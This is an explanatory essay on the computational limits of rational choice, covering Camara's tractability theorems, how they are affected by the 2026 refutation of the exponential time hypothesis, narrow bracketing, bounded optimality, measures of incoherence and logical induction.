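In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara gives an example in which narrow bracketing can halve the payoff. A man chooses whether to get an apple if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and he makes the same choice for an orange. He likes both fruits equally but can eat only one before the other spoils. If he picks heads for the apple and tails for the orange, he is certain to get a fruit. But if he brackets narrowly, considering each fruit alone, heads and tails look equally good, so he may pick heads for both and get nothing half the time. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, a narrow bracketer will pick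 heads for both and get a fruit only 51% of the time.

### Problems that no known program solves quickly

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the time needed to solve it grows as its description gets longer. A problem is tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length. For 60 items, a program that takes n² steps for n items needs 3,600 steps. A program that tries every combination of the items needs about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ steps, which would take more than 36 years at a billion steps a second.

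3-SAT is the standard example of a problem that seems intractable. Suppose a host receives a list of demands about a party, each with three parts, such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Cat comes." A guest list meets a demand if it makes at least one of the parts true. 3-SAT asks whether any guest list meets all the demands. The host can check a proposed list quickly by going through the demands one by one, but finding a list that works seems much harder. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that is faster than trying every list, but each extra guest still multiplies its running time by about 1.6.

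NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so are hundreds of problems that matter in science and industry. Nobody has found a polynomial-time program for any of them. The conjecture that none exists, called P ≠ NP, is still open, but Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of the theoretical computer scientists who responded believed it.

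### Utility functions that a program can maximize

Camara applies these ideas to expected utility. An agent faces n decisions at once, with a few options in each. Every option is a lottery, and the same chance event can affect several decisions, as the coin did with the two fruits. A menu lists the options for each decision, so its description is short, but the number of possible combinations at least doubles with every decision added. Camara asks for which utility functions a program can maximize expected utility exactly, in polynomial time, on every such menu.

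Theorem 1 covers symmetric utility functions, which treat the decisions as interchangeable. An investor has one if a dollar from one stock is as good to her as a dollar from another. If P ≠ NP, exact maximization is tractable for such an agent only if its utility function is a sum of separate terms,

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ),

where xᵢ is what the agent gets from decision i. An agent with a utility function like this loses nothing by bracketing narrowly, so a program can find its best combination quickly, provided that f itself is easy to calculate. For every other symmetric utility function, the problem is NP-hard.

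This excludes most of the utility functions that economists use to model investors. An investor who cares only about her total income has the utility function f(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ). This is a sum of separate terms only if f is a straight line, and then she is indifferent between any gamble and its average payout. If she is cautious about her total income, no polynomial-time program can find her best combination on every menu. The difficulty comes entirely from risk, because if every option were a fixed sum of money, she would take the largest sum in each decision.

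To prove the theorem, Camara shows that an agent that always maximized exactly could be used to solve other hard problems. The man with the fruit is the easiest case. Suppose the host wants to fulfill as many of these wishes as possible:

1. Ann or Ben comes.
2. Ann stays away or Cat comes.
3. Ben or Cat stays away.

Finding the guest list that fulfills the most two-part wishes is a problem called MAX 2-SAT. It is NP-hard, although a program can quickly check whether any list fulfills all of them. The problem becomes a choice among lotteries if someone draws one of the wishes at random and the man picks one of two tickets for each guest. Each ticket gives him a piece of fruit if the drawn wish is the one in the table.

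| Guest | "Comes" ticket pays on | "Stays away" ticket pays on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Wish 1 | Wish 2 |
| Ben | Wish 1 | Wish 3 |
| Cat | Wish 2 | Wish 3 |

The man can still eat only one piece of fruit, so his utility is the largest of the xᵢ. His three tickets correspond to a guest list, and he gets a fruit exactly when that list fulfills the wish that comes up, so his expected utility is the share of the wishes the list fulfills. If he picks "comes" for everyone, he gets a fruit on wishes 1 and 2, and his expected utility is 2/3. If he picks "stays away" for Ben and "comes" for the others, he gets a fruit every time. Each ticket alone has the same chance of winning, so a narrow bracketer cannot tell which guest list is better.

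The same translation works for any number of guests and wishes, and it takes polynomial time. So a program that always picked the best tickets in polynomial time could also be used to solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time, which would mean that P equals NP.

Other utility functions need more elaborate tickets. Suppose utility is the square of the total. With the tickets above, a wish would bring a utility of 4 if both parts were true and 1 if only one was, although the host cares only whether the wish comes true. Camara splits each wish into three equally likely cases and adjusts the prizes. A fulfilled wish then brings an expected utility of 14/9 whether one or both parts are true, and an unfulfilled wish brings 6/9. The general proof does something similar for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum, using either MAX 2-SAT or the equally hard problem of fulfilling as few wishes as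 possible.

### Decisions that depend on each other a little

Many decisions are not interchangeable. In another of Camara's examples, a woman chooses where to live and what to buy. Gasoline is worth more to her in Los Angeles, and snow boots are worth more in Chicago. If she chooses between the two cities and decides whether to buy each of 20 products, she has 2,097,152 possible combinations. But once the city is fixed, the value of each product doesn't depend on which others she buys. She can therefore decide on each product separately for each city, then compare the two resulting plans.

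Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. The agent goes through the decisions in a fixed order and works out what it would do in each one, given the possible outcomes of a few decisions it hasn't reached yet.

The method works only if the decisions have few links between them. These links form a graph in which each decision is a dot, and a line joins two dots if the utility function can't be split into one part that ignores the first decision and another that ignores the second. The graph's Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots, all joined to one another, that you can get by deleting dots and merging dots that a line joins. In the two-city example, every line runs to the choice of city, so the number stays the same however many products there are. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

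A dynamic bracketing program can maximize any such function exactly in polynomial time, as long as the utility of a single outcome is easy to calculate (Theorem 3). Exact maximization is intractable for every other utility function (Theorem 2). In both theorems, the program can use a hint, such as a map of which decisions are linked, that may depend on the length of the problem but not on its content.

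If the decisions are interchangeable, lines connect either every pair of dots or none. In that case, only sums are Hadwiger separable, which agrees with Theorem 1.

### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent that can't maximize exactly may settle for a guaranteed share of the maximum. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and an investor has 98 decisions to make, numbered 1 to 98. In each, she chooses between two options. The "own number" option pays $1 if the ticket has the same number as the decision, and the "shared" option pays $1 if the ticket is number 99 or 100. She wants to maximize the expected square root of her total winnings.

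| Her choices | What she wins | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|
| Shared every time | 2% chance of $98 | 0.198 |
| Own number every time | 98% chance of $1 | 0.98 |
| Shared once, then own number | 99% chance of $1 | 0.99 |

The last plan is the best one available. A narrow bracketer picks the shared option every time, because it is twice as likely to pay, and gets only 20% of the best possible result. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 tickets, the narrow bracketer would get 2%.

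Camara proves (Theorem 4) that if a tractable rule satisfies the expected-utility axioms, the share of the maximum it can guarantee falls to zero as the number of decisions grows, for this objective and many others. The theorem assumes that no polynomial-time program solves 3-SAT, even with hints of polynomial length. A rule that satisfies the axioms maximizes the expected value of some utility function, though not necessarily the investor's own objective. If the rule is also tractable, that function must treat a large number of the decisions as unrelated. On a menu like the one above made up of those decisions, the rule will repeatedly pick the shared option.

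A greedy rule does much better. It takes the decisions in order and picks the option that adds most to the expected square root, given the choices already made and assuming that later decisions yield nothing. Here it picks the shared option first. A second shared option would add only about 0.008, while an own-number option adds 0.01, so the rule picks own-number options from then on and reaches the best plan.

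The greedy rule isn't always this successful, but it guarantees at least half the maximum whenever adding more never makes things worse and returns diminish. The rule breaks the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. The person who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar gives survival the same kind of priority.

Camara calls the result a choice trilemma. For these objectives, a rule can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: being tractable, satisfying the axioms, and guaranteeing a fixed share of the maximum.

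Giving up only continuity would not be the best way to resolve the trilemma. Another rule computes the choices that the greedy rule and some tractable, consistent rule would make, then takes the better of the two. It never does worse than the consistent rule on any menu of this kind, and it guarantees half the maximum. But it follows one utility function on some menus and a different one on others, so no single ranking of the options fits its choices. For the man who can eat only one fruit, Camara also describes a rule that chooses partly at random and guarantees about 63% of the maximum.

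These guarantees concern the worst menu the agent could face, and a consistent rule may do well on most others. They also concern only a single menu, so the theorem doesn't show that a greedy agent would be safe from a trader like the dean, who makes a series of offers.

### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Theorem 2 needs a stronger assumption than Camara's other results. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns how the running time for 3-SAT grows. In the party example, it means that each extra guest multiplies the worst-case running time by at least some fixed factor greater than one. Theorem 2 assumes the non-uniform version, in which this holds even for programs that receive hints.

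In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes time roughly 2 to the power of n·log log n/√log n, up to a constant in the exponent. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the time doesn't multiply by any fixed factor with each added guest. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of the other algorithm on October 16 without human input. Neither algorithm needs hints, so the version of the hypothesis behind Theorem 2 is false too.

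| Theorem | Result | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A symmetric utility function is tractable to maximize only if it is a sum | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| 2 | Any utility function is tractable to maximize only if it is Hadwiger separable | Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis | Proof fails |
| 3 | A Hadwiger separable function is tractable to maximize | None about hardness | Stands |
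| 4 | For some objectives, tractable rules that satisfy the axioms guarantee no fixed share | No polynomial-time program for 3-SAT, even with hints | Stands, with one step replaced |

Camara proved Theorem 2 by contradiction. The proof assumes that an agent can tractably maximize a utility function whose Hadwiger number grows faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Corollary 2 in Camara's paper shows how to turn that agent into an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. While the hypothesis stood, this was a reason to conclude that no such agent could exist. Such algorithms now exist, so the proof no longer rules out the agent.

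The conclusion of Theorem 2 may still be true even though the hypothesis failed. Fortnow makes the same point about the many other results that depended on the hypothesis. Part of Theorem 2 also holds under the weaker assumption behind Theorem 4. By Corollary 1, if the Hadwiger number grows as fast as some power of the number of decisions, a tractable agent could solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time with hints, which that assumption rules out.

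The functions in between are in doubt. One example is a function whose Hadwiger number is the square of the base-2 logarithm of n, or about 400 for a million decisions. An agent that tractably maximized it could solve MAX 2-SAT with d variables in about 2 to the power of √d steps, up to a constant in the exponent. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT takes far longer. So the new algorithms give no reason to think that such functions are tractable, but Camara's argument that they are intractable no longer works.

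Theorem 1 assumes only that P ≠ NP, and the new algorithms are far from running in polynomial time. Theorem 3 describes a working program, so it doesn't depend on any problem being hard.

The printed proof of Theorem 4 needs a small repair. It cites Theorem 2 to show that a tractable, consistent rule has to treat many decisions as unrelated, but Corollary 1 can be used instead. Corollary 1 implies that the Hadwiger number grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of decisions, so the rule still has to treat ever larger groups of decisions as unrelated. The guaranteed share therefore still falls to zero, although the proof no longer establishes how fast.

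The paper has not yet appeared in a journal. Camara's website lists it as in revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, and the version posted there dates from November 2021. Camara's doctoral dissertation, *Complexity in Economic Theory* (2022), gives the same theorem with the same step in its proof.

The new algorithms don't make hard decisions any easier in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store one that large. Fortnow adds that the algorithm brings nothing new for other NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

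### The cost of consistent beliefs

An expected-utility maximizer also needs probabilities, and these can be just as hard to calculate. A complete table of someone's beliefs about 20 yes-or-no questions contains 1,048,575 independent numbers. A Bayesian network describes such beliefs much more briefly. It links each question to the few others that bear on it directly, and gives the probability of each answer given the answers to those others. These probabilities determine all the rest, but the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating the rest exactly is NP-hard.

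To see why, suppose the host tosses a fair coin for each guest to decide who comes, and a bell rings if the resulting guest list meets every three-part demand. An agent knows exactly how this works. The probability that the bell rings is the fraction of possible guest lists that meet all the demands. It is above zero exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so an agent that could always calculate it could solve 3-SAT. Estimating the probability to within a factor of two is no easier, because the agent would still have to tell zero from a very small number.

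If the agent wants only a rough figure, it can simulate the coin tosses. A thousand simulated parties give the bell's probability to within a few percentage points, which is good enough for many bets. But simulation is slow when the agent has to learn from a rare event. Suppose the bell, which rings about once in a million parties, has just rung, and the agent wants to know how likely it is that Ann came. The agent would have to simulate millions of parties to get a handful in which the bell rang. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating such probabilities is NP-hard in general. As with utility functions, some cases are easy. If each question has direct links to only a few others and the links form a tree, a program can calculate the probabilities quickly.

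OpenAI's algorithm can also count the guest lists that meet every demand, so in principle it can compute the bell's exact probability in less than exponential time. But for any party small enough for a computer to represent, it would still go through every possible guest list.

An agent with the wrong probability can accept a bet it is certain to lose. Suppose no guest list meets all the demands, so the bell can never ring, but the agent gives it a 1% chance of ringing. The agent will then pay a cent for a worthless ticket that promises $1 if the bell rings. But a bookmaker can't be sure of this profit without first solving the 3-SAT problem. Ramsey's bookmaker had a much easier job, since he only had to notice that 60% and 60% add up to more than 100%.

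### Worst cases, human brains and finite records

One objection to these theorems is that they are about worst cases, which an agent may rarely meet. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, answers with the example of a program that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. If the program hadn't finished after a minute, a sensible person would stop it and pick something that looked reasonable. That would be a good way to decide, but expected-utility theory requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that anyone who raises this objection is really objecting to the theory's definition of rationality.

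This is a fair reply to anyone who insists on exact consistency, but it leaves open that an agent might satisfy the axioms on almost every menu it faces. The theorems don't show how often a limited agent will violate the axioms, which is one reason theories of bounded optimality evaluate an agent's whole program by its average performance.

Polynomial time is also a crude measure of efficiency. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) revisits a 1965 paper in which the mathematician Jack Edmonds called algorithms "good" if they were efficient enough to use. Recht argues that complexity theorists have since forgotten the practical problem they set out to solve. The October algorithms fit his argument, because they transformed the theory without speeding up any real calculation. But the crudeness of the measure mostly favors Camara's conclusions. A program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable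 even though it is far too slow to use, so real agents face tighter limits than those in the theorems.

Camara's proofs treat the agent as a Turing machine, an idealized computer, and humans are not Turing machines. Camara replies that the results need only the weaker assumption that people can't quickly solve problems for which no efficient program exists. If an investor could always pick her best combination, the host could write his wishes as menus of lotteries, show them to her and read the best guest list off her choices, which would contradict that assumption. Experiments also suggest that computational difficulty affects people much as it affects machines. *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reports that people's performance and effort appear to follow complexity theory's ranking of which instances of a problem are harder.

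A result from 2011 seems to point the other way. Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman studied a consumer who chooses goods within a budget, a problem that looks NP-hard. By Camara's summary, if some utility function fits a finite record of her purchases, then one that is tractable to maximize fits it too. Such a record therefore could not show that she had solved a hard problem.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of choice. The consumer's purchases involve no risk, and the record contains only the choices she has made. Camara considers what an agent would choose from every possible menu, including menus it will never see. A program can choose perfectly from any finite list of menus by memorizing the answers. Requiring tractability therefore adds nothing to an explanation of a shopper's past purchases, but it does constrain an agent that has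 to choose consistently from menus it wasn't prepared for.

### How people bracket

People bracket narrowly even when the whole problem is small. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people had two decisions to make together. They chose between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most took the certain gain and the risky loss.

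| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain and risky loss | Gains $240 | Loses $760 |
| Risky gain and certain loss | Gains $250 | Loses $750 |

The second combination has the same odds and is $10 better either way. The economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker later showed that this can happen to almost any narrow bracketer. Their result, as Camara describes it, applies to people who care about total income, even when the lotteries are independent. Unless a narrow bracketer's attitude to a given gamble stays the same however rich she is, some menu will lead her to a dominated combination. Many people in their experiments chose a dominated combination.

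Choices don't always reveal whether someone brackets narrowly or broadly. If the best option in each decision is the same whatever happens in the other, narrow and broad bracketers choose alike. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) sets out when an observer can't tell them apart. An experiment meant to distinguish them therefore needs decisions where the best option in one depends on what happens in the other.

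Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, ran three experiments of this kind. Subjects divided money among risky investments, divided money between people, and shopped for fruit under rules that fixed how much each basket was worth to them. Depending on the experiment, between 40% and 43% of subjects made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 15% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. A theory that allows more patterns of choice will fit more people by chance, so Ellis and Freeman also adjusted for how precise each theory's predictions were. After that adjustment, narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects, broad bracketing 13%, and something in between 6%.

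Even when Ellis and Freeman's subjects made mistakes, they did not err toward broad bracketing. In one shopping task, a narrow bracketer should have bought one apple and a broad bracketer none, but many subjects bought two.

Computational hardness can't directly explain these results, because Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had only four combinations, which anyone could have compared. People may bracket out of a habit that serves them well in larger problems, or because they never notice that the decisions interact. Camara's theorems show that a consistent agent with many interchangeable decisions has to bracket in order to choose in a reasonable time, but they don't show that people bracket for this reason.

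## How much inconsistency a limited agent should accept

Consistency takes time and computation, so a limited agent has to decide how consistent to be. Suppose a trading program has a flaw that makes it rank a few pairs of contracts inconsistently. Removing the flaw would cost 50 units. Leaving it costs the program 10 units in one decision out of a thousand, or 0.01 units per decision on average.

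The repair is worth making only if the program has more than 5,000 decisions ahead of it. With 1,000 decisions left, the program should keep the flaw, because the expected loss is only 10 units. If the repair also adds a check that uses 0.02 units per decision, it isn't worth making however long the program runs.

If an adversary finds the flaw and triggers it in every decision, the program loses 50 units in five decisions. Even a small chance of meeting such an adversary can justify the repair. With a 1% chance and 1,000 decisions left, the program's expected loss rises from 10 units to about 110. A program that trades only in competitive markets faces less risk, because those markets limit exploitation.

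The program could also wait to make the repair until its losses reach 50 units. The losses and the repair together would then never exceed 100 units, even against an adversary, and their expected total would be only about 11. But waiting works only if the program detects its losses and no single loss can be ruinous.

### Deciding how long to think

These calculations were easy because we knew how often the flaw would matter and how much harm it would do. Finding that out also takes effort, and an agent can put more effort into investigating the flaw than repairing it is worth.

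The economist Herbert Simon proposed that limited agents satisfice, meaning that they search until they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level. Suppose a woman scores apartments from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the effort of each viewing is as bad for her as losing 2 points. If the best apartment so far scores 80, one viewing in five will turn up a better one, by 10 points on average. Another viewing therefore gains her 2 points on average, which only offsets the effort, so she should take the first apartment that scores 80 or more. If the effort were as bad as losing 8 points, her aspiration level should be 60.

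To set the level at 80, she had to know how the scores were distributed and do some arithmetic. The statistician I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as maximizing expected utility while taking into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. But working out how much deliberation is worthwhile also takes deliberation, and so does working out how long to spend on that, which is known as the regress problem. A chess player with two minutes for a move could spend them all deciding which lines to examine.

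An agent can stop the regress by following a rule that it doesn't reconsider each time. Many chess programs limit how many moves ahead they look. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes plans as working similarly, so that someone who has decided to go to the shop can keep walking unless something surprising happens. The textbook also describes AI systems that choose how precisely to calculate based on the stakes. Such rules often work well, but that doesn't show they are the best available.

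In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging the agent's whole program instead of its separate acts or deliberations. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V is the expected utility of running l on M in the environments E. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. By contrast, no program can always find the perfect move before its clock runs out.

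Russell and Subramanian describe a mail-sorting machine that has to put each envelope in a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has a quick procedure that takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 points on average, a medium one that takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and a slow one that takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the next envelope always comes after 8 seconds, the machine should run the slow procedure. But suppose the next envelope is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then has to use the best answer it has finished.

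| Program | Average points per envelope |
|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The medium procedure now beats the slow one. The slow procedure would still do better whenever the next envelope takes 9 seconds to arrive, but this is no reason to change the program, because the machine can't predict when that will happen. There is also no regress, because the machine runs its program without first evaluating whether to run it.

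The difficulty then falls on whoever writes the program, since designing a bounded-optimal agent is hard in general, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Russell and Subramanian propose a weaker goal, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on all sufficiently hard problems, it does at least as well as any rival when given a machine faster by some fixed factor. They show how to build such programs for any kind of time pressure, though the fixed factor may matter a great deal in practice.

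The psychologist Lieder (2020) applies bounded optimality to people and calls the result resource rationality. On this definition, people are rational if their cognitive strategies make the best use of their limited time and mental resources. Suppose someone hears a number and then estimates a city's population by starting from that number and adjusting it step by step. If each step takes the same effort but improves the estimate less than the one before, he may do best to stop early, though this leaves his estimate too close to the number he happened to hear. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that models of this kind can reconcile the mind's impressive abilities with people's apparent irrationality.

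A habit can be explained as optimal given the time and effort that thinking takes, but this explanation is informative only if there is separate evidence about that time and effort. A theorist who may assume any amount can make almost any habit look optimal, much as a free choice of utility function can make any behavior look consistent.

### Measuring inconsistency by guaranteed loss

An agent that can't repair all its inconsistencies needs to know which ones are serious. The woman who gave both rain and dry weather a 60% chance was certain to lose 20 cents on her two $1 tickets. If the tickets had paid $100 each, she would have lost $20, but her beliefs would have been no more inconsistent. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) therefore measure inconsistency by the highest ratio of guaranteed loss to bet size that a bookmaker could achieve.

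Her rate is 0.1 if we divide the 20 cents by the sum of the two $1 stakes, and 0.2 if we divide by the larger stake. The bookmaker can't raise this rate by making the tickets pay different amounts. If the ticket for dry weather paid $1.25, her guaranteed loss would fall to 10 cents, on total stakes of $2.25. If it paid $1.50, she could break even.

We could also measure the size of a bet by the most that one side could lose on it, but this can give odd results. Suppose one person will pay $1.01 for a dollar bill and another will pay $5. If we divide each person's loss by the most that person could lose, both have a rate of 1, because each is certain to lose that amount. Dividing by the $1 stake, as we did with the rain tickets, gives rates of 0.01 and 4.

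Schervish and colleagues also apply their measure to a common practice in statistics. A statistician wants to know whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and measures it with random error. However large the error, she uses a test with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0. When the error is small, she prefers this test to one with a 10% chance, which implies that she would pay at least 72 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the quantity is 0. When the error is twice as large, she prefers the 5% test to one with a 1% chance, which implies that she would sell the same ticket for 70 cents. Buying at 72 cents and selling at 70 guarantees a loss. Dividing that loss by the most she could lose on each bet gives a rate of about 0.024, and the most damaging choice of tests raises it to about 0.083.

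A low rate of incoherence is worth having only if beliefs that are closer to coherent are better in some way. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel 2017) gives the main argument that they are. It proves that certain ways of becoming less incoherent make beliefs more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be.

For the woman with the tickets, we can measure inaccuracy by the Brier score. For each claim, we take the difference between how strongly she believes it, from 0 to 1, and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). The score is the sum of the squares of these differences, and a lower score is better.

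| Belief in rain and in dry weather | Score, whatever the weather | Rate of guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 55% and 55% | 0.505 | 0.05 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

An agent benefits even if she moves only halfway toward coherence, which matters when she can't go further. But the proof covers only moves straight toward the nearest coherent beliefs. If she moves in another direction, she may become more coherent but less accurate.

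### Repairs that make choices worse

Even the straight path can lead to worse decisions. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses a man called Joshua who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. He believes heads to degree 20%, but he also believes tails to degree 20%. He has to choose between two bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Value given the coin's real chances |
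|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Risky | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua relies on his 20% belief in heads and gives tails the remaining 80%, he picks the risky bet, which is the better one. The nearest coherent beliefs are 50% and 50%. If he adopts them, no bookmaker can exploit him and his Brier score is certain to improve, from 0.68 to 0.50. But he now values the risky bet at 2.5 and the safe one at 3.5, so he picks the safe bet and gives up 0.8 on average.

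Joshua's original beliefs were also unreliable, because he would have picked the safe bet if he had gone by his belief in tails. He needs to raise that belief to 80%, using what he knows about the coin. Konek points out that beliefs of 20% in heads and 79.4% in tails would leave Joshua slightly open to a Dutch book, but would guide him at least as well as 50% and 50% in every choice between two bets on the coin. Konek concludes that a guaranteed loss is a sign of a defect but a poor measure of how much the defect matters.

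Konek proposes measuring beliefs by how well they guide the agent across all the choices it might face. He proves that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, an agent with a pair of incoherent beliefs like Joshua's can always move them toward coherence in a way that is certain to improve them on both measures. This preserves much of De Bona and Staffel's case. But Konek doesn't fully defend the assumption that the two measures are similar enough, and some standard pairs are not.

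Inconsistency can also rise or fall by luck. Suppose a man is 90% confident that it will rain and 20% confident that it will stay dry, which gives him an inconsistency rate of 0.05. He then reads a forecast that is six times as likely to be issued before a dry day as before a rainy one. If he applies Bayes' rule to each belief separately, both end up at 60% and his rate doubles to 0.1. A forecast pointing just as strongly toward rain would have cut it to about 0.01. For reasons like this, the philosopher Boris Babic argues that comparisons of how rational incoherent agents are depend too much on luck.

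Another danger is that an agent's faults may offset each other. Besharov (2004), in *Second-best considerations in correcting cognitive biases*, describes people who overrate what their effort will achieve but also give too little weight to the future. Suppose that working h hours brings a student a later benefit of 10h and causes him h²/2 of discomfort now. When deciding how long to work, he counts future benefits at 80% of their value. But he also overestimates the benefit by 25%, and since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, he works the right number of hours.

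| His faults | Hours worked | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 50 |
| Undervalues the future only | 8 | 48 |
| Overestimates the benefit only | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| Neither | 10 | 50 |

In Besharov's example, an overconfident person also undervalues the future, which makes him dynamically inconsistent because he plans to work longer than he will want to when the time comes. If he corrects only the inconsistency, he is worse off, because the two biases had been offsetting each other. The exact offset is contrived, and biases can just as easily add up as cancel out. Besharov argues that someone who knows only some of his biases therefore can't tell whether correcting them will help. When correcting a bias takes time or effort, it can also be rational to correct it only partly.

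A method of choosing may become less consistent as it improves. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of a buyer choosing among automatic cars.

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

If a car buyer always takes the cheaper car and looks at safety only to break ties, her choices are transitive, but she will give up three stars of safety to save a dollar. A better rule is to treat prices less than $1,000 apart as equal and then compare safety. Under this rule she may prefer car A to B and B to C, because in each pair the prices are close and the first car is safer, but prefer C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper. The rule improves her choices in many ordinary cases but makes her preferences cyclic.

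She could be both sensible and consistent by giving each safety star a dollar value and including it when she compares cars. This would take more work, because she would have to decide on that value and look up the safety rating of every car, including those far outside her price range. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how often she will face a cycle, just as whether to repair the trading program depended on how often its flaw mattered.

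This doesn't contradict De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which compares sets of beliefs. The buyer is choosing between methods, and the less coherent method may give better results on average. In the extreme case of Camara's trilemma, every tractable and consistent rule does badly on some menus.

### Standards for agents that are still calculating

Some inconsistencies are impossible for any agent to fix. Each digit of π is fixed, so the laws of probability require a coherent agent to be certain of it, even if the agent has had no time to calculate it. Making beliefs about mathematics in general coherent is harder still. The forum post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* notes that no program can give probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction.

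Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, suggest using the rate of guaranteed loss as a guide to beliefs about mathematical claims. Suppose an agent gives a 50% chance to the claim that some distant binary digit of π is 1. A bookmaker who knew the digit could make the agent lose a sure 50 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, so the agent's rate is 0.5. The rate would be 0 if the agent were certain of the right answer and 1 if it were certain of the wrong one. But the agent can't use the rate to decide whether to raise or lower its probability until it has calculated the digit.

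*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard that a program can meet while it is still calculating. Every day, the program posts prices for tickets that pay $1 if a given mathematical statement is true. The traders who can buy and sell these tickets are also programs, and they must choose their trades in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if, judged by the outcomes that proofs have not yet ruled out, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A program meets the standard, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader can exploit its prices.

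This standard makes the prices track any pattern that a fast program can find. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, explains that if the prices never came to reflect such a pattern, some trader could use it to exploit the market. Suppose no fast program can predict distant decimal digits of π better than chance. Then the price of a ticket on the digit 7 will approach 10 cents as the digits get more distant. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling tickets and profit without limit. The price for any single statement settles over time, and in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability.

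The standard sets no requirements that must be met by a given date. A trader that made a billion dollars and then stopped would not have exploited the market in this sense. *Logical Induction* proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so its prices for the first million days could be nonsense. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

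Logical induction is about beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues developed a similar standard for choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each time it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

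- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between what it promised and what it delivered must grow without limit.

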